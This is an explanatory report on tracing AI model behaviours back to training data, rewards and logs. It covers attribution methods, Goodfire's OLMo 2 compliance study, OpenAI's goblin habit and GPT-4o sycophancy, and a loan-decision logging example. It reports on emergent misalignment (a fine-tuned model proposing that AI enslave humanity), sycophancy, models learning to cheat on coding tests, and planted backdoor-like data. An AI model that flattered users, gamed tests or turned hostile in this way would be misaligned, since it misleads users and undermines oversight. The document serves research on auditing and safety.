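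Such cases are probably common in text collected from the web, which is full of copies and paraphrases. Removing documents in groups can address this, but $n$ documents form $2^n$ groups, so someone has to choose which to remove. A method called datamodels samples them at random. It trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts the behaviour from which documents were included. If each subset contains half of the documents, P makes a difference in the half of cases where Q is absent, so P and Q each get a score of 0.5. If each subset contains 90% of the documents, each score falls to 0.1. Both scores are correct for their subset size, so an auditor who reports one has to state how large the subsets were.

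A model can learn from related text what it would have learned from a deleted example, even if no copies of that example remain. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. The models still learned to accept such phrases, because related constructions remained. For the same reason, a company that deletes every example of an unwanted behaviour may find that the retrained model still shows it.

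### How TracIn, TRAK and probes differ

TracIn follows the training run instead of analysing its end point. When gradient descent takes a step on example $z$, the loss on a test case changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^{\top}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a model has two parameters, the slopes are (0.3, −0.2) for the test case and (0.5, 0.1) for the training example, and the step size is 0.1. The product is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13, so the step should lower the test loss by about 0.013. Adding up these products over the run gives the example's total credit. In practice TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints, which needs no Hessian but ignores what happened between them.

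If TracIn followed every training step, it would, unlike datamodels, give most of the credit to whichever of the two documents came first. The model would learn the claim from that document, so the slope for the other would then be small. Retraining with one document left out at a time would give each a score of zero. These methods define credit differently, so more computing power wouldn't make them agree.

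TRAK aims to approximate the results of datamodels without hundreds of training runs. It treats the network as a linear model near its trained parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the results over a few trained models. Barez and colleagues report that TRAK's quality is comparable to that of datamodels, with much less computation.

Probe-based methods compare activations rather than parameters, to find training examples whose internal representation points in the same direction as that of the behaviour. They are fast, and their results are often easier to interpret, but they do not estimate the effect of removing an example from training. A high score is a reason to suspect that an example contributed to the behaviour, and retraining without it is needed to confirm this.

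Searching for matching text is simpler than any of these. The tool OLMoTrace finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. This works well for memorised facts but explains little about skills. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model translating a short English text about a dog and a frisbee into Chinese. The most influential training examples, according to gradients, were translations on an unrelated subject: English sentences about pop singers, with rather poor Chinese versions.

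### Checking the scores

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways to test an attribution method. One compares its scores with the results of retraining, and the other checks whether it ranks known examples near the top.

The most common retraining test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data, predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset, and correlate the predictions with the actual results. A perfect method would score 1 and random guessing 0. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) found that the best methods reached about 0.64 on a very small language model. On a model with 160 million parameters, chance differences between runs were too large to tell the methods apart. The test needs hundreds of training runs, so nobody can apply it to the largest models,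 which auditors most want to check.

Planting examples in the training data is a less demanding way to test a tracing method. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of harmful examples into a large harmless one and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. Their method ranks training examples by combining activations with the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 99.6% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted ones. The figure was 42.5% for LESS, a gradient-based method, and 5.6% for the original influence function.

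The gap is impressive, but a method may find planted examples without measuring influence, because they tend to look alike and to differ from the rest of the training data. Nautival's results support this concern, since gradient-based attribution did no better on planted backdoors and wrongly labelled examples than simple measures such as the similarity of internal representations.

Sindlinger and colleagues combined the two tests. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and removed every sentence that had it from the corpus. They then trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the rest. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. On average the highly ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property,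 and the proportion that did varied with the property, the model's size and the method.

Facts seem to be especially hard to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, a standard keyword search was better than an influence method at finding such documents. The influence method may still have worked, since a document can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it. But an auditor who looks for the source of a claim at the top of the list will often not find it there.

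### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Most tests of attribution use behaviours that researchers planted, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies one that nobody intended. It appeared in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a family of open language models from the research institute Ai2. Before preference training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused them on their own, but often complied if the user added an instruction about format. For example, it always refused a plain request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with a 50-word limit.

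The preference data consisted of 378,000 pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. Goodfire ranked them as follows:

1. Find 150 harmful requests with a format instruction that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards.
2. Feed both answers to the earlier checkpoint and average its activations over each answer. Subtract the result for the refusal from the result for the harmful answer, then average these differences over the 150 requests. This gives one direction that represents the behaviour.
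3. For every training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely this difference points in the direction found in step 2.

In the pairs at the top of the list, the request was harmful or explicit, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Goodfire then changed the data, repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint, and measured the rate of harmful answers to 120 real user requests that had not been used in the ranking. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut that rate by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%.

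Removal is the better evidence of what caused the behaviour. Swapping takes away the push towards compliance but also adds a push towards refusal, so it could reduce a behaviour that came from somewhere else. The larger figure shows that swapping is a stronger remedy, but it also made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

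The remaining 37% of the behaviour is harder to interpret. Some may come from pairs further down the list, and some from earlier training that preference training only brought out. In Goodfire's own comparison, the probe did best when 30,000 pairs were removed, but a gradient-based method and a language model that rated the answers for toxicity both did better for the smallest removal. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

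The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, so Goodfire could look for a cause among those models. Dropping every pair that involved any of four suspect models reduced harmful answers by 84%, but this is a large cut to the dataset, and would remove over a third of all pairs if the 20 models had contributed equally. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 requests one by one. The 84% reduction is good evidence that the choice of source models mattered, but weaker evidence that these four caused the behaviour.

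The cause can be traced further back, to how Ai2 chose the pairs. Ai2 had GPT-4o grade the answers to each request against a set of criteria, then accepted the highest-scoring answer and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. So the pairs that taught the model to comply existed because GPT-4o had scored a compliant answer above a refusal. An auditor who examined only the list of 30,000 pairs would recommend deleting them. Examining the grading as well might lead the auditor to recommend changing the criteria, which would also protect the next dataset.

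Outsiders could do this work only because the checkpoints and the data are public. Ai2 quotes the researchers as saying they did not have to guess which part of the process produced an effect, because they could change one part and measure the result.

Goodfire's later study, *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), tried to predict such effects before training. The company ran about 260,000 preference pairs through a model whose internal concepts it had already interpreted, and recorded which concepts distinguished the accepted answers from the rejected ones. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model later learned. They also led to groups of examples that testers would be unlikely to look for, including one in which the accepted answers were stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Another group taught the model to give more web links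 on sensitive subjects, almost all of them invented. Goodfire could only partly reduce the invented links, so finding the responsible data did not guarantee a fix. The company sells a product based on this method, which is a reason to want independent replication.

### A training set made for experiments

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, worked with a training set that they could alter. Their model predicts a missing column in a table, given some completed rows, and learns to do this from artificial tables. They generated 5,000 such tasks and recorded how each was made, such as whether it had missing values or contained a shortcut, meaning a column that correlates with the answer by coincidence, like the hospital label in the X-rays.

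They ranked the tasks by their estimated influence on the model's performance on 22 real datasets. They then removed some tasks and trained from scratch with the same number of updates, so that a shorter run could not explain the difference. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Removing the top 5% of tasks lowered it by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003. These effects are small, but their order matches the estimated ranking.

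The records allowed a comparison of TracIn and influence functions that is usually impossible. TracIn was better at finding tasks that contained shortcuts, which one would expect to be the most influential for mistakes caused by shortcuts. These tasks were 1.81 times as common in its top 5% as in the whole set, against 1.60 times for influence functions. But influence functions were better at finding the shortcut tasks that mattered. When Bouadi and colleagues looked only at shortcut tasks, and removed either the highest-ranked ones or a random selection, the gap between the two results was 0.030 for influence functions and 0.023 for TracIn.

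Auditors are likely to make this mistake because a list of examples that all look relevant is very persuasive. In the same study, a method that ranked tasks by the similarity of their internal representations did worse than random removal. Goodfire's probe also compares representations, yet it beat the gradient-based method on OLMo 2. The probe may have done better because it compares the difference between two answers instead of overall resemblance, but the models and behaviours differed too much to be sure. Neither result justifies trusting a method on a new model without retraining at least once.

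Rankings of categories were slightly more stable than rankings of single tasks. When the researchers repeated the influence estimates with different seeds and checkpoints, the correlation between rankings was 0.85 for tasks and 0.91 for the recorded properties of tasks. One shortcut task can often substitute for another, so a claim that "shortcut tasks contributed to this error" may hold up better when the analysis is repeated than a claim about a single task.

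### Narrow training with a broad effect

In all these cases, someone reading the highest-ranked examples could see how they related to the behaviour. Two findings from 2025 show that this is not always possible.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of a model writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia (2026), it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) first reported this work and gave the effect its name.

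Someone who searched the training data for hostility to humans would have found only computer code. An automatic judge that scored each example for toxicity, like the one in the OLMo 2 study, might well have passed them all. Control experiments show that insecure code alone is not enough to make models hostile. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. It appeared only after training on examples in which the model gave insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

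If the company deleted all the insecure code, the hostility would disappear. The auditor would then know which data were responsible, but not which feature of the data mattered. Changing the stated purpose while keeping the flawed code separates the effect of the purpose from that of the code. The result suggests that the model learned something more general than a coding habit, perhaps a tendency to act against the user. How training on one task spreads to others remains unclear, according to Nature Asia. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open Qwen model, so an auditor should not expect every model to respond in the same way to the same data.

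### Traits passed on through numbers

In the other finding, even the framing of the examples doesn't reveal the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) started with a "teacher" model that had a trait such as a preference for owls. They had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the results. The student came to prefer owls too, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

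When the teacher was a misaligned model, the student also produced harmful output, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, but the version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports that it occurs mainly then. An unrelated model trained on the numbers usually learns nothing about owls, which is evidence against the idea that they contain a hidden message any reader could decode. The researchers acknowledge that they tested mostly simple traits, and the mechanism needs further study.

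The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The study covers open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the paper's explanation is right, the same numbers could pass on a trait under one training method but not another, and an explanation of where a behaviour came from would be incomplete if it named only the data.

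Neither a person nor a language model can find the cause here by reading the data. Gradient-based methods don't depend on what a text means, so in principle they could detect that training on these numbers moves the student towards preferring owls. But the effect may be spread over thousands of sequences, each with a tiny score, in which case the auditor would learn nothing from a list of the top ten. It makes more sense to test the whole set at once. The company could replace it with sequences from the same model without the trait and retrain the student. If the preference disappears, it came from the teacher and not from training on numbers as such. The auditor has to know which model generated the numbers to think of this test, and if that is recorded anywhere, it is in the provenance record.

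### When someone wants a particular answer

Attribution scores can determine who gets paid for data and who gets blamed for a failure, so some people have reason to influence them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) examines joint training, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model without sharing their data. It finds that a single participant could greatly increase its measured contribution without making the model less accurate. Checks for damage to the model would therefore miss the manipulation. The manipulation also changed honest participants' scores, lowering most of them.

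A company can get a convenient result without changing the data, by choosing which attribution method to use. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the desired claim and ignore negative results from the others. In the example of the two documents about the drug, the publisher of P could cite leave-one-out retraining, which gives P a score of zero. The publisher of Q could instead follow the training run step by step and attribute the behaviour to P because it came first, and both calculations would be correct. An auditor can limit this by fixing the method, the behaviour and how much data to remove before seeing any scores, and by asking the company to retrain once without the examples the method selects and once without an equal number chosen at random.

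## Tracing a behaviour to a reward signal

Methods for tracing a behaviour to training data usually assume that the data was fixed before training began, so removing one document leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so removing one attempt changes an update and may change every later attempt.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) points out that this makes the question "what did that attempt contribute?" ambiguous. An auditor could replay the log without the update from that attempt and keep all the later attempts as they were. Or they could go back to that moment, skip the update and let the model make new attempts from there.

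A replay and a rerun can give opposite answers. For example, a coding model might start out cheating on 5% of its tasks. Cheating usually earns an average score, but one early cheat happens to earn a very high one, so the model begins to cheat often. A reviewer notices and starts to penalise cheating, which falls to 1% by the end of the run. A replay without the lucky cheat still contains all the penalties, so cheating might end at 0.5%. In a rerun without the lucky cheat, cheating never becomes common enough for anyone to notice, and it stays at 5%. Compared with the replay, the lucky cheat appears to have increased cheating in the final model, but compared with the rerun, it reduced it.

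Rege proves that such reversals can occur in a learning problem with only two steps, and gives the general relation:

$$\text{effect in a rerun} = \text{average effect in a replay} + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\, F(c)$$

Here $c$ is one possible sequence of later attempts, and $F(c)$ is the behaviour of the model that this sequence would produce. $\dot{Q}(c)$ is how fast the probability of the sequence changes as the early attempt gets more weight. With a fixed dataset, $\dot{Q}$ is zero and the two effects agree. In general, replaying cannot supply the last term, because a log does not show how the surroundings would have responded to a different model. An auditor can still calculate this term from the log if the model influences later data only through its own choices, with known probabilities, and if the logged run covers the choices the model might make in a rerun. When training takes very small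 steps, the gap between the two effects becomes small.

*RL-IF* (2026) similarly separates an optimisation effect from a sampling effect and estimates both across many rounds of training. An auditor who suspects the reward may want to test its influence separately. *D'BEAST* (2026) does this for driving agents by replaying a fixed log and removing either a whole update or only the penalty attached to it. Removing only the penalty shows whether the agent's decision depends on how the developer scored an experience rather than on the experience itself.

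### How a slight preference grows

A reward makes any trait more common if outputs with that trait tend to score higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show this for an idealised form of training that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of output $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward, the trained probability is

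$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes. When $\beta$ is small, the share of outputs with a trait changes by about $\beta$ times the covariance between the trait and the reward, computed over the model's own outputs.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and these answers score 0.5 higher than the rest. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of a goblin answer by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, so the share rises to 1.6%. After ten equal rounds it is 60%. This can happen even if the scorer doesn't reward goblins themselves. It may reward lively writing, and this model's lively answers may happen to mention goblins. Sober's toy similarly sent the black balls to the bottom because they were small. Under the formula, this kind of training cannot raise an output's probability from zero, so a reward may explain why a habit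 spread without explaining where its first instances came from.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an older case from OpenAI, in which Paul Christiano's team over-optimised a language model for a reward based on positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, probably because the people who had ranked the examples found them cheerful, and the model learned to steer every text towards a wedding. Most of the transitions made sense, but at least once the model broke off a story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

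### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented inquiry of this kind concerns a harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated why its models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first investigated the model's use of "goblin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases ruled out the possibility that staff had only begun to notice an existing habit. They did not show that training was responsible, since users might have been asking more questions about fantasy games.

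With GPT-5.4 the habit became more common, and OpenAI looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT then offered several personalities, each created by a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The one for "Nerdy" described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions in Nerdy responses, relative to all other responses, was therefore

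$$\frac{0.667 / 0.025}{0.333 / 0.975} \approx 78$$

For example, if a million responses contained 3,000 mentions, the 25,000 Nerdy responses would contain 2,000 of them, or 80 per thousand responses. The other 975,000 responses would contain 1,000, or about 1 per thousand.

OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly, and a factor of 78 makes that explanation very hard to defend. Two other explanations are still possible. The prompt alone may have been enough, because a model told to be playful and nerdy might mention goblins without any special training. Or the people who chose Nerdy may have been more inclined to talk about goblins themselves.

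OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. Some contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and others did not, so differences in what users asked could not explain differences in score. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs containing either word higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

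The company does not give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the reward had no overall tendency to favour creatures, it would favour them in about half of datasets, and the chance of 16 or more out of 21 would be only 1.3% if the datasets were independent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The comparison does not show whether the scorer favoured the creatures themselves or the playful sentences around them. This does not affect whether training would spread the habit, but it matters for repair, because a scorer that rewards playfulness may favour some other tic once the goblins are gone.

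A third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only with it. The company therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The prompt alone could not explain this, because a model that mentioned goblins only when told to be nerdy would not have mentioned them more often without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses. That is plausible, but both rates would also have risen together if some other part of training had favoured creatures everywhere.

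### Model outputs as training data

OpenAI also found a way the habit could have spread. Developers often reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the Nerdy reward favoured outputs with goblins, more of those outputs would have entered the fine-tuning data, where the model would learn to imitate them without any scorer. The model would then produce more outputs with goblins, some of which would also become fine-tuning examples.

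A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, but it never launched with the Nerdy personality, so users selecting Nerdy cannot explain the increase. The examples show that the habit could have reached GPT-5.5 through its fine-tuning data, but not how many of its goblin mentions came from that data. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the reward itself may still have been influencing the model.

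An experiment on small models suggests that such transfer depends on what the model learned earlier. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that all mentioned goblins. When the training used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the models mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate about 62 percentage points higher than under others. Across three training prompts, an average of 0.4% of answers under prompts not used in training mentioned goblins.

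The result was different when the model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. Further training under one of the three prompts raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 46% to 68%. Reused outputs could have prepared OpenAI's models in a similar way if they entered the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt attached.

These models learned the habit from examples, not from a reward. But Zhao and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning on programming problems, with a scoring test it could cheat. They trained it under a single prompt, which described an expert programmer, and cheating under that prompt rose from zero to 50% of answers. Under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating, the rate was 54%. Behaviour rewarded under one prompt can therefore spread to another with no earlier preparation, at least in a model with 4 billion parameters.

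### The missing retraining run

The direct test would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and with everything else unchanged. OpenAI reports no such run. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the personality, but retiring a prompt does not change a model's parameters. The fall therefore confirms that the prompt brought out the habit, but it is not evidence of how the model acquired it.

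If a later model stops mentioning goblins, OpenAI will not know whether the change of reward or the filter was responsible. Separating their effects would take four training runs, with and without the reward and with and without the creature examples. Even that might miss part of the reward's influence, because earlier models already shaped by the same reward wrote some of the examples. Removing all of its influence would mean starting again from a model that predates the first reuse of goblin outputs as training data. That expense would be out of all proportion to a verbal tic, and OpenAI was probably right to avoid it. But the same evidence would be much less satisfactory for a dangerous behaviour. It strongly supports the claim that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but only more weakly the claim that this reward caused the goblins everywhere else.

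OpenAI also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid mentioning creatures, which suppresses the habit without removing it. *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (TidBITS, May 2026) reports that ChatGPT, during a long conversation about a presentation, called a file conversion "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". This is a single anecdote, but it is what one would expect while the cause is still in the parameters.

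### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had faced a more serious case a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the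 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Restoring the old version showed that something in the update had caused the flattery, but not which part. Three changes give eight combinations to train and compare, and this update contained more than three. Testing each change alone would not have found the problem either. Suppose the main reward pushes against flattery with a strength of 2.5 and each of three changes pushes towards it with a strength of 1. One or two changes would not produce flattery, but all three together would. Removing any one of the three and retraining would end the flattery, so each would appear fully responsible. In the earlier example of two documents containing the same false claim, removing either one changed nothing, so neither appeared responsible. An auditor who removes causes one at a time can therefore attribute the behaviour to every cause or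 to none, depending on how the causes combine.

Other evidence makes it reasonable to suspect the thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues took questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models, which are networks trained to predict what people prefer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it where correction did. But the study did not test OpenAI's own reward, and OpenAI published no comparison like the one that singled out the Nerdy signal.

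OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. They included no specific test for sycophancy, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A trial cannot reveal a fault in a reward if it measures success in the same way. Thumbs ratings are among the measures OpenAI uses in such trials, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in them.

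### A planted cause

Neither inquiry could check its answer, because nobody knew the true cause. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known cause. The paper introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of open tools for testing whether attribution methods can find the rollouts from which a model learned a behaviour.

The behaviour was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". A model with 1.5 billion parameters was first trained on ten supervised examples of this, then for 1,000 steps with reinforcement learning. During the first 200 of those steps, a program gave a large bonus to some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT". Success was the share of 20 test prompts for which the model produced the word.

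Nautiyal had confirmed that the bonus mattered in a closely matched earlier experiment, which applied it throughout training. Retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the measure by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 for three random seeds, or seven, three and six of the 20 prompts. Removing equally many random rollouts changed nothing. The goblin inquiry lacked this kind of evidence. However, the reward explained only part of the behaviour. With the first seed, the model still produced the word on about 65% of the test prompts after the removal, because the ten supervised examples had already taught it the association. The earlier runs were also done before Nautiyal introduced some of the checks that each run had started afresh and finished properly.

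The attribution methods then had to find the rewarded rollouts without retraining. Most compared the gradient of each training step with the gradient that would make "QZXBT" more likely. The table gives the share of their selected rollouts that had received the bonus. It also gives the result of ranking steps by gradient size alone.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
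| Size of the gradient only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random order | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |

The similarity method did much better than random order, but a ranking that used no information about the behaviour did about as well. On two of the three seeds, that ranking beat every targeted method.

The training algorithm, GRPO, explains this. It has the model attempt each task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four attempts all score 0, no attempt differs from the average, so the group contributes no update. If one of them gets a bonus of 8, the average becomes 2 and the standard deviation 4 (dividing by $n - 1$), so the four attempts get weights of +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The bonus creates a large gradient where there would have been none. Ranking steps by size therefore identifies the steps at which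 the model learned something, and in this experiment most of those fell in the period when the program was giving bonuses.

When Nautiyal looked only at early steps in which training had changed the model, every method performed close to chance. All the rollouts in a step shared one combined gradient, so no method could distinguish the rewarded rollouts from the others.

Computing a separate gradient for each rollout removed that obstacle but exposed another. At the checkpoint that Nautiyal analysed, 82–93% of the answers already contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the model. The probability the model assigned to each answer therefore identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did. After a correction for this, the method based on the gradient's direction ranked an answer with the word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time on the three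 seeds, where guessing would give 50%. The gradient's size alone gave 73%, 52% and 74%. On a fresh set of answers from the second model, the direction method's score fell from 62% to 53%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. An auditor with only one run and one set of answers could have concluded either that the direction method worked or that it did not.

The results for single tokens were more encouraging. Nautiyal took the gradient for the made-up word alone and compared it with a target built from places where the word occurred in real answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, clearly above zero for all three seeds. In a whole answer, the few tokens that carry the behaviour contribute little to the gradient compared with all the others. The target has to come from a realistic context, though. When Nautiyal placed the word at the start of a reply,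 the similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. Scoring particular words or passages may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, but Nautiyal presents this as an unproven lead.

These results come from one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word. The reliance on gradient size may be specific to algorithms that divide by the standard deviation. The planted word was also unrealistically easy to find, since a text search combined with the reward scores would have identified nearly all the rewarded rollouts. The same search would work fairly well for goblins, but flattery has no single word to search for. Auditors would need attribution most in cases like flattery, and nobody has yet shown that the token-level signal survives there.

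Nautiyal could not analyse the original rollouts individually because the training logs contained only hashes of their text, so the analysis used new answers from a saved checkpoint instead. A company that keeps only hashes could not repeat OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without goblins, which requires the text of each rollout and a separate score from each reward signal.

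## Logs, and the system's own account of its reasons

Rollouts and reward scores help to explain how a system came to behave as it does. But someone whom a bank turns down for a loan wants to know why that one decision was made. The main evidence for this is a log, the record that a system keeps of its own operation.

### One refused loan

Suppose a lender screens applications with a language model. On 14 March at 10:42, Ana applies for €12,000. The lender's software adds her bank statements and its lending policy to the model's input. The model queries a credit register, which shows one missed payment, and outputs "refuse". A caseworker confirms the refusal nine seconds later. Ana complains on 20 November, because the register had recorded the missed payment by mistake and has since corrected it.

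With a complete log, the lender can reconstruct what happened. If one field is missing, a particular question has no answer:

| Missing from the log | Question that nobody can answer |
|---|---|
| Model version | Did this model have a fault that a later update fixed? |
| Full input, including standing instructions | Had the lender told the model to be stricter that week? |
| Retrieved documents | Did the model receive the current lending policy or an old one? |
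| Sampling settings | Would a second attempt have given the same answer? |
| Tool calls and results | What did the credit register report on 14 March? |
| Times | Did the register correct its entry before or after the refusal? |
| Human interventions | Who confirmed the refusal, and did that person open the file? |

The sampling settings are easy to overlook. A language model gives every possible next word a score, $z_i$, and picks one at random with probability

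$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that at $T = 1$ the model picks "refuse" for Ana 60% of the time and "refer to a colleague" 40% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ it picks them 69% and 31% of the time, and as $T$ approaches zero it always picks "refuse". A logged "refuse" looks the same in all three cases, but at $T = 1$ Ana could fairly complain that chance decided her outcome.

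In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, not only those of the model. An agent's surrounding software controls what reaches the model, and a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because that software did not pass on all the error messages. They also recommend keeping each tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. A log of an agent's screen can still miss earlier events, such as the user or the agent agreeing to a website's data policy in a previous session.

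### Replaying the decision

With a complete log, an auditor can load the same model version, supply the recorded input and random seed, and see whether the output is again "refuse". The auditor has to take the register's answer from the log, because the live register now gives a different one. If an agent had deleted a file, the auditor would need a copy of the disk from before the deletion, in an isolated environment where a second deletion does no harm. Even then, rounding differences between runs can occasionally change a word. If the log also contains the probabilities the model assigned, the auditor can check whether the rerun produces nearly the same ones.

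A successful replay shows that the recorded version produces the refusal when given the recorded input, but not which part of the input was responsible. To find that out, the auditor changes one part of the input at a time and reruns the system. If deleting the missed payment lowers the probability of "refuse" from 60% to 10%, while changing Ana's address leaves it at 60%, then the payment mattered and the address didn't. These reruns show how the output depends on the input, but not the mechanism or the origin.

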